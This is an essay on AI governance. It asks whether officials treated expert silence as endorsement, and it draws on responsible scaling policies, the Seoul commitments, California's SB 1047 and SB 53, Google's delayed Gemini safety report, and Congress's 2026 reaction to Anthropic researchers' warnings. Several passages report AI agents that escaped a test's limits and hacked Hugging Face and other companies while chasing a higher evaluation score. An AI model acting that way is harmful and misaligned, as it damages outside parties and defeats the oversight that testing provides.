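Officials usually explain themselves in public when they back a company's promises, criticise a model release or veto a bill. In the cases below, they cited experts who had spoken, often ones they had chosen themselves, and no official gave a lack of expert objections as a reason. This is some evidence that officials don't knowingly rely on silence, but it is weaker than it looks because they seldom have to explain a decision to leave a lab alone.

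### Two predictions about safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. A month later, two researchers disagreed publicly about what would happen when governments took an interest in such policies. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, defended RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as a practical route to a pause in AI development.

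Under Hubinger's plan, labs would promise to stop scaling up their models once the models showed certain dangerous capabilities, and to resume only after meeting set safety standards. Governments would see the policies in place and make them compulsory. Later, a lab whose models might be capable of taking over would have to stop until it could show that it understood their inner workings well enough to rule out deception.

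Hubinger thought this was more practical than simply calling for a pause, because the people who wanted one hadn't said what would end it. Companies and governments also give up future benefits more easily than present ones. Hubinger argued that governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has committed to a standard and the other 20% is going ahead without it.

Simeon Campos, who founded the ratings organisation SaferAI, replied eleven days later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Campos compared the policies with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. Standard practice is to decide how much risk is acceptable, estimate the current risk, and reduce it to that level. The labs' policies listed capabilities that would trigger precautions, but didn't say how likely a catastrophe could be before the lab had to stop.

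In the United States, a nuclear reactor's design must keep the theoretical chance of core damage to about one in 10,000 a year. Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers how likely a model at the next danger level in Anthropic's policy was to cause human extinction in a given year, and some of the answers were above 1%. This informal poll proves little, but the policy contained no figure to compare with its results.

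Campos expected labs to push for weak versions of these policies. Policymakers would struggle to tell a weak version from a strong one, because the differences were in the details and nobody had quantified the risk. They would probably accept the weak version, since it seemed to offer safety without slowing anything down. To prevent this, Campos wanted every lab to open its policy with a warning that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

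In the discussion under Hubinger's post, a commenter worried about policies that looked adequate to governments but weren't, and considered them much worse than obviously inadequate ones. Hubinger shared that worry but thought good advocacy could prevent the problem.

Neither prediction depends on experts' silence. Campos thought officials would misjudge the policies because of what labs said about them, and labs were discussing them publicly. That October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause an "extreme position" while explaining the company's policy on a podcast.

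By early 2024, officials could also have read reservations about safety frameworks from people who supported them. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Gabe accused of the "loudest silence", wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with the UK government's guidance and recommended that companies define risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

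### Whom the UK government quoted in Seoul

Seven months after that argument, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would keep their models below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says that thresholds should be set with input from "trusted actors", including governments, but doesn't claim that any expert had approved the companies' plans.

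The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, did quote experts. Three ministers and heads of government praise the agreement, followed by 22 other people. Of those 22, thirteen worked for or advised companies that had signed it, one ran an industry body, and eight came from universities, think tanks and safety organisations.

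Several members of the AI safety community welcomed the commitments. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was excited that so many companies had agreed to set red lines. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI called the commitments "crucial and historic". Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was then sponsoring SB 1047, was listed as an adviser to xAI and said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but added that voluntary commitments would obviously need to be accompanied by other regulation.

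The announcement includes no critics, as one would expect of a press release, so their absence tells us little about what ministers believed. Eight people outside the industry had given their approval in writing, so ministers didn't need to infer it from silence.

The announcement could still mislead a legislator, who may read its 22 favourable comments and assume that other experts feel the same way, as participants in Weaver and Hamby's experiments assumed about people outside a conversation. The legislator can't tell whether the government's press office approached 22 people or 50. Silence from Campos and other critics would then look like agreement, but only because Barnes, Bengio and others had spoken.

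The comments have also become less relevant as the frameworks have changed. In its first policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't justify releasing one itself. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already reached a dangerous threshold or was about to. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that four labs had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

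An official who cites the Seoul comments in support of a lab's current framework is therefore relying on silence, assuming that experts who welcomed the original promises would have spoken up if they disliked the changes. Bengio has spoken up, by urging safety researchers to leave the labs. Assuming that everyone else on the list still approves would be risky, since few people correct a quotation in an old press release.

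### The veto of SB 1047

While the companies made voluntary promises in Seoul, California's legislators were trying to make similar ones compulsory. SB 1047 would have required developers of advanced models to write safety plans, submit them to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

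Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 at the end of August, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By then experts were arguing about it in public. Academics and organisations had taken positions, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had published an article against the bill in early August.

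Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, came out against SB 1047 in mid-August, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She mentioned Li, whom she called California's leading AI academic, and the concerns of her colleague Zoe Lofgren. She didn't mention Hinton or Bengio, who backed the bill. Pelosi was choosing between experts who disagreed, and nothing in her statement suggests that she drew any conclusion from the silence of others.

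In September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such risks. The letter was unusually strong evidence because many signatories worked for companies that opposed or had criticised the bill. It also made the silence of other lab employees more noticeable, since thousands of them hadn't signed.

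Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, he objected that the bill would regulate models by how much computing power and money they took to build, and so would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He thought such a law could give the public "a false sense of security" and that regulation should follow evidence about how AI was developing.

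He didn't name any individual expert on either side. He mentioned risk analyses that experts were leading for his administration, and said he would work with technology experts, ethicists and academics on a better approach. He didn't mention the lab employees' letter or the employees who hadn't signed it.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He didn't claim that the labs had the danger under control. Since he already accepted the warning, at least in public, more warnings from safety researchers would have had little effect. Researchers could have been more persuasive by addressing his technical objection and explaining why the largest models deserved separate rules.

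In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Newsom's real reasons may have differed from those in his veto message. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and a governor has obvious reasons not to cite that. But if lobbying mattered most, he was again responding to people who had spoken rather than to silence.

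### The experts behind SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Li had opposed SB 1047, and Cuéllar was among the experts who praised the Seoul commitments. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency from companies, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting incidents. It explicitly avoided arguing for or against any particular bill.

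Wiener used the group's work when he expanded SB 53 that summer, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that the group had recommended "sound principles" for AI policy. Newsom's office said the law responded to the group's recommendations, and Newsom said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

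These texts cite experts' approval of principles, not of the law or any lab's framework. The working group favoured third-party assessments, but legislators removed the requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. A reader who saw only the announcement might assume that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were satisfied with that change. They may have been, but the announcement is not evidence of it, and the group had said it was not taking sides on legislation.

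The officials who made safety frameworks compulsory relied on a few experts chosen by the governor. A larger group might have given them the same advice. But if three people speak for the whole field, officials will hear about disagreements only if those three report them.

Silence may have made SB 53 easier to pass, since the bill met milder opposition than SB 1047 had. Pelosi didn't campaign against it, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 only qualified support. Legislators could reasonably have inferred that fewer people would fight this bill, but that inference was about opposition, and probably concerned companies and members of Congress more than safety researchers, most of whom had wanted something stronger.

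### New York and the European Union

Other governments have since copied the idea of a mandatory framework. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Hochul said the law built on California's and gave the country's leading technology states a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. A governor who follows another state can rely on its decision without asking again what experts think. If California's officials had misread the experts, New York could have repeated the mistake even if its own officials never interpreted the experts' silence.

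In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice that shows how to comply with the AI Act. Those that build the most capable models and sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and assess each model against those limits. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultations.

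The EU process gave experts a much better chance to object than a press release does. The drafters published several versions and asked for comments on each, so silence from a participant who had read them would be stronger evidence of approval than silence from someone who only knew that labs had frameworks. But a participant might have stayed silent because they thought a flawed code was better than none, as a government might when it lets a text pass under a silence procedure.

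### Who predicted better

Governments have turned voluntary policies into law, as Hubinger predicted, but at least in California this hasn't led to the pause he described. A lab there must follow its framework but largely decides how strict the framework is, which is close to the outcome Campos feared.

By the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post thought the plan looked worse than before, because even Anthropic had not yet written the stricter requirements it had promised for more dangerous models, and the political climate made lasting regulation less likely. The commenter also complained about voluntary policies, and Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of the plan.

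It is harder to tell whether Campos was right about the cause. He predicted that officials would accept weak frameworks because they couldn't tell them from strong ones. But California's legislators passed a stronger bill in 2024, then narrowed its successor to get past a governor and an industry that had blocked the first. Legislators who understood the difference might have done the same, so the law's weakness is poor evidence that officials thought experts were happy with weak frameworks.

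Criticism of frameworks continued after they became law. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that labs' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and include too little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. A legislator who wanted to amend SB 53 could use this criticism if they found it.

### Google's late safety report

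Officials rarely have to approve a new model, so they have fewer occasions to give reasons when a company releases one. In the clearest recent case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and five months later a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro |
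| 3 April | A Google executive says the report is missing because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google appears to have broken its promises |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with test results |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish their letter |

Critics had raised the problem almost immediately. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports. When the model card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). The parliamentarians' letter came twenty weeks after Fortune's report.

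The campaign group PauseAI UK came up with the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The full text names 63 supporters, slightly more than the 60 in press reports. They were 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The signatories complained that Google had published too little about outside testing and had refused to tell journalists whether the UK government's AI Security Institute was involved. They asked Google to treat any publicly available model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name the testers of every model. They also cited Hinton's and Bengio's estimates that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

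They didn't quote any expert on this release, including the one who had criticised the model card. The experts in the letter are famous, and the quoted estimates would have applied equally to any frontier lab. An expert who objects to a detail of a particular release may therefore reach legislators only indirectly, by giving campaigners an issue to campaign on.

Most of the 63 had probably never thought about Gemini's model card, given how little García Martínez found that British parliamentarians knew about AI. Some may have assumed all was well because they hadn't heard any complaints, in which case the emails corrected them. The emails would have worked either way, so we can't tell from the letter which was more common.

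Silence about other companies would be even harder to interpret. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without any safety report, and researchers had criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. A minister who inferred from the letter that British parliamentarians were content with xAI would have been mistaken.

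### The testers in Google's reply

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It told TIME that these other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google's reply is the closest anyone in this episode came to using experts' silence as approval. The company offered the testers' involvement as reassurance, but an official who read only its statement couldn't tell what any of them had found.

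The testing also came later than the statement might suggest. Google told TIME that it had given the AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it to the public, so the institute had no test results on which to base an objection before the release. An official who took its silence in March as a sign that the model had passed would have been wrong, because the institute had not yet tested it.

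Evaluators have warned against reading their tests as approval. When the UK institute, AISI, began testing models, it said its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It describes its job as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. According to Raconteur, others argue that nobody can use such tests to declare a model safe or unsafe while institutes use different methods.

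METR's published purposes are similarly modest. It evaluates models to understand what they can do and to try out ways for outside evaluators to work with labs. Neither purpose involves deciding whether a company should release a model. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. That disclosure helps an official judge how freely METR could criticise the model, but a reader could still mistake METR's participation for support.

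After reviewing an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work, METR said that it agreed with the company's assessment. Since METR can state its agreement explicitly, officials shouldn't assume it approves when it tests a model and publishes only measurements.

Labs describe outside testing more favourably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says such tests provide "additional evidence" for claims about its models' capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to check its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests. In one such review, OpenAI says, the reviewers pointed out gaps that mattered to its decisions, and the company addressed them. The public learned of these objections only because OpenAI chose to mention them.

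Testers may also publish too late to influence the first reaction to a model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, since renamed, jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They published their technical report four weeks after the release. Until then, an official could have known that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found.

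A disclaimer in a long technical report won't help an official who sees only a lab's one-sentence statement. Evaluators could ask labs that name them to include a short note beside the name, stating what the evaluators tested, when they had access and whether they formed a view on the release. If every lab did this, officials would have much less need to guess what the evaluators thought.

### When officials ask about testing directly

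In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that sources told the Financial Times this had caused concern among British officials. The missing test worried these officials rather than reassured them. They were better placed than most legislators to notice it, since the institute is part of their own government and had tested Anthropic's earlier models.

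Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, took a similar approach that month. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the committee's letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked how confident the government was that labs were testing models properly before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

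A widely reported accident prompted Onwurah to ask about the testing. She didn't suggest that it was adequate because evaluators hadn't complained, or inadequate because they hadn't vouched for it. This fits McCubbins and Schwartz's account of legislators who wait for an alarm, except that the alarm was the accident, not an expert's warning. The letter doesn't show whether she believed before July that silence meant all was well.

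### Reasons officials don't give

A belief that silence meant approval could have shown up only in the texts that favour safety frameworks. An official who vetoes a safety bill or criticises a release has little reason to mention that experts approve of a lab. The texts that favour frameworks are the UK government's announcement in Seoul, the findings in SB 53, and Newsom's announcement when he signed it. None of the three cites a lack of objections.

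How much that tells us depends on how readily officials would admit to relying on silence. Suppose it is equally likely that silence influenced all three texts or none of them. If officials who rely on silence mention it half the time, there is only a one in eight chance that all three texts would leave it out. The probability that silence had influenced them should then fall from 50% to 11%. If they mention it only one time in ten, it should fall only to 42%. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three texts as independent.)

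One in ten seems closer to the truth. "Nobody complained" is a weak argument for a press release, especially when a government can quote 22 supporters. Officials may also infer approval from silence without realizing it. A minister who has never heard a serious objection to safety frameworks may feel that they are sensible, and sincerely give transparency or innovation as the reason for supporting them.

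Officials also write public statements with their audience in mind. Newsom's veto message had to satisfy safety advocates, technology companies and the legislators whose bill he was rejecting. The British government wanted its summit to look like a success. Staff who write such documents pick experts who support a decision already made, so even a quotation may not show who influenced it.

The larger gap is in cases where officials did nothing, which is where expert silence would probably matter most. No governor has to publish a message on why the state didn't investigate a framework, and no minister has to explain why Meta didn't receive a letter about Llama 4. If officials left those cases alone because they assumed experts would have complained about any problem, the public record would look the same as if the officials had never heard of the framework or the model.

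Internal documents would be better evidence than public statements. British civil servants presumably briefed ministers before the Seoul summit on how outsiders would react to the commitments, and Newsom's staff would have prepared advice on both California bills. A researcher could use freedom of information requests to look for phrases such as "experts are broadly content" and check what each was based on, although exemptions for policy advice would keep some of the documents secret. If officials cited Barnes and Bengio in a briefing, that would show they were relying on what experts had said. If they cited nobody and wrote only that they expected no significant criticism, that would be evidence that they had read silence as approval, which public statements can't provide.

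## What happened in Congress after lab researchers spoke out in September 2026

In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers said publicly that the technology they were building could kill everyone. If members of Congress had been taking lab staff's silence as approval, the warnings should have surprised them and changed what they did. Dozens of members called for action within days. But two senators said a series of hacks by AI agents had removed their doubts, and the leaders who control what Congress votes on showed little urgency.

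### From the July letter to Bengio's appeal

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents hacked outside companies during a test |
| 23 July | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish an open letter |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 9 September | OpenAI urges Congress to pass national safety requirements |
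| 11 September | Joe Benton explains leaving Anthropic |
| 15 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson says the industry can regulate itself |
| 8 October | Yoshua Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave the labs |
| 19 November | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |

Before the researchers spoke out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week later.

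The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), between the two disclosures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day.

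The signatories were not defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also backed the idea in a company statement, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nothing in the letter would have given a legislator reason to doubt that lab staff approved of their companies' safety frameworks. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that others know it, and so on. An employee who privately favoured tools for coordination could now see that people at rival labs did too.

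Coxon resigned in open dissent after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Other researchers had quit labs with similar warnings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the difference this time was that key people still at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who had defended safety frameworks in 2023 as a route to a pause, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried.

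None of them objected to a particular framework or release. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that racing would force it to cut corners, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. His comments would not have corrected an official who assumed that experts thought Anthropic's framework was adequate. But he did contradict the broader belief that people inside the labs think they have the danger under control.

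Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before explaining why. Benton had planned to write about the decision eventually, but did so sooner because of Coxon's resignation. Benton said many former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building but felt trapped, because they expected less conscientious people to take their place if they stopped.

Benton thought restraint needed political will, as well as legal protection for companies that might otherwise break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. Political will was unlikely to appear while outsiders couldn't see inside the labs, where a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public knowing. On this account, legislators lacked information, whether or not they drew any conclusion from researchers' silence.

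In his October appeal, Bengio declined to judge people who stay at labs. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, including much better access to information and resources, but argued that their safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He also quoted Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among colleagues, who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. If Coxon is right, a researcher's decision to stay is poor evidence of approval.

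Bengio was more willing to draw conclusions from how chief executives behaved. Sam Altman and Amodei had recently given speeches much like his own at the UN Security Council. Altman had said "we have a choice", and Bengio replied that the lab heads weren't acting like people who believed it. If Nate Soares's account of his conversations is accurate, some officials judge researchers the same way.

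### What members of Congress said they had learned

Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, an article for the news site Semafor, that some lawmakers were "jolted awake" by the warnings. The phrase, which is Gold's and not a lawmaker's, suggests that these lawmakers hadn't been paying attention, rather than that they had believed experts were satisfied.

Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier statements by lab staff, and included lawmakers who don't often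 engage forcefully in debates about AI.

Two members responded directly to Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but Sanders had already been calling for AI regulation. The most senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Neither member said they had previously thought lab researchers were content.

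The anonymous Democrat supported creating a special committee on AI because they thought it would be a waste for their own staff to learn about AI in depth when the committee could "do that work for me". Given that view, their office probably wasn't tracking which safety researchers had commented on Anthropic's framework.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who were pressing for a vote on their bill to set up a federal testing programme, gave the clearest description of a changed mind. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which they said that hacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Those doubts were about AI agents, not about what experts thought of the labs.

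Sponsors of later legislation also cited the hacks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Her colleague Don Beyer mentions both the incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Safety groups likewise wrote, in a letter to Senate leaders organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts together demanded a strong response.

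Many of the members who already followed AI used the moment to promote their existing bills. Ted Lieu pushed his proposal for a compulsory "kill switch", and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act. The members who newly spoke up had mostly said little about AI before. If officials had been relying on experts to raise the alarm, we would expect the most surprise from members who knew the field well enough to expect objections. The pattern fits inattention better than misplaced trust in experts' silence, although reporters chose whom to quote and few members explained their thinking.

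### What a reaction can reveal about earlier silence

Like the British parliamentarians' letter about Gemini, the reaction in Congress doesn't show what lawmakers believed beforehand. A legislator who assumed in August that lab researchers were comfortable with their companies' safety work could have called for a hearing in the same words as one who had never thought about those researchers.

A survey in August could have separated them. Suppose a pollster had asked 200 members what most safety researchers at labs thought of their employers' precautions, and 50 said the researchers were satisfied while 150 said they didn't know. If 30 of the 50 then called for new laws after the resignation, compared with 45 of the 150, the rates would be 60% and 30%. That would suggest that correcting a false belief had a large effect of its own, unless the two groups differed in some other way, such as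 party. If the rate were 30% in both groups, the warning would have had much the same effect whether or not a member had misread the silence. (All these numbers are invented.)

The episode is better evidence about speaking out than about silence. Many members of Congress responded, at least in public, when a few more lab researchers spoke out. Neel Nanda had doubted that they would. The response supports Soares's view that it matters who is speaking, because the warning itself was hardly new. As Nolan points out, a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

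The comparison with July also suggests that the number of people who speak out isn't all that matters. More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter, yet Reuters found a broader reaction to one resignation and a few supportive colleagues than to earlier statements by lab staff. Other differences may help explain this. Coxon accused two companies by name, while the letter's signatories asked for tools, and his post reached a very large audience. By September, members of Congress had also had several more weeks to hear about the hacks.

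Others were lobbying Congress at the same time. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, publicly called for mandatory national safety rules, and the company emailed congressional offices asking them to act. Heads of large AI companies then called for a slowdown. When Representative Greg Landsman told Axios that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation, he might have been thinking of Lehane as much as Coxon.

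### Whether the resignation produced the Senate bill

The most prominent proposal in September was a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The draft allowed the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

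Some reports credited Coxon's resignation with helping to prompt the bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), a trade article, said the resignation had "motivated largely" the senators' work, attributing this to people who had spoken to Semafor. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) went further and said the resignation had brought the three senators together on one bill.

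Gold's article for Semafor doesn't support either version. Gold's sources called the bill the only viable option before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it the following week. Gold describes it as already "in-the-works" and reports that labs and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on the draft text. This was two days after Coxon's post, very little time to agree on a bill, draft it and send it to outsiders for comment.

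Thune had also started working on the legislation before the resignation. He told Reuters in late July, weeks earlier, that he had been working on it "for quite a while". His and Klobuchar's aides said it built on a bill that the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The researchers' speaking out may have sped up the bill's release. Thune had given no release date in July, and by 10 September people expected the bill within a week. Klobuchar told Semafor it was clear that "we need to act now and not wait." But the senators may have planned a September release anyway, since Congress was about to leave for the elections. OpenAI's disclosure had also given them another reason to hurry.

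The bill's expected introduction didn't happen. Disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold in October, according to Newsquawk, citing the news outlet Punchbowl. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosures about AI risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against developers. As with California's SB 53, legislators were responding to a stated objection.

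The House was also working on AI legislation before September. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, only seven weeks after releasing the longer draft it came from. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

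### Officials who heard the warning and discounted it

Johnson, who as Speaker controls what the House votes on, said a week after Coxon's post that the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated and that companies could "self-police". He argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, and that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Several senators told Roll Call that Senate Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day.

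The House had only four days in session left before the November elections, so we can infer little about what most members believed from the lack of a vote. Johnson's reasons are more informative. If he had been leaving the labs alone because he thought their researchers were content, he could no longer think so after they spoke out, yet he gave several other reasons for still leaving the labs alone. Either he had never relied on the researchers' approval, or he didn't take their objections seriously.

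David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, also thought the labs should restrain themselves. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return, and preferred product liability to a system of government approval. However many warnings a lab gave, Sacks and Johnson could still ask why it hadn't slowed down.

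Amodei later proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public. For example, a large lab might welcome audits that a smaller rival couldn't afford.

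An official who thinks Amodei would ask for regulation whether or not AI was dangerous will learn almost nothing from his request. The campaigner in the earlier table, who objects to nearly every framework, presents the same problem, except that Amodei's suspected motive is commercial. Officials may also tire of hearing from the same people. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and the White House regarded AI executives as a political liability.

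Coxon is harder to accuse of self-interest. He resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by inflating the company's valuation. He did keep his equity in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, but telling investors that the product might kill everyone seems unlikely to help sell shares. Sacks could reply, as some British parliamentarians had argued, that talk of superhuman systems makes a company sound valuable.

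The anonymous Democrat doubted Coxon for a different reason, finding the prediction too extreme. Giving up equity shows sincerity, but a legislator can believe Coxon is sincere and still think he is mistaken.

### The federal bills in early December

By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill was not among the three.

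| Bill | Sponsors | How it would check models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |

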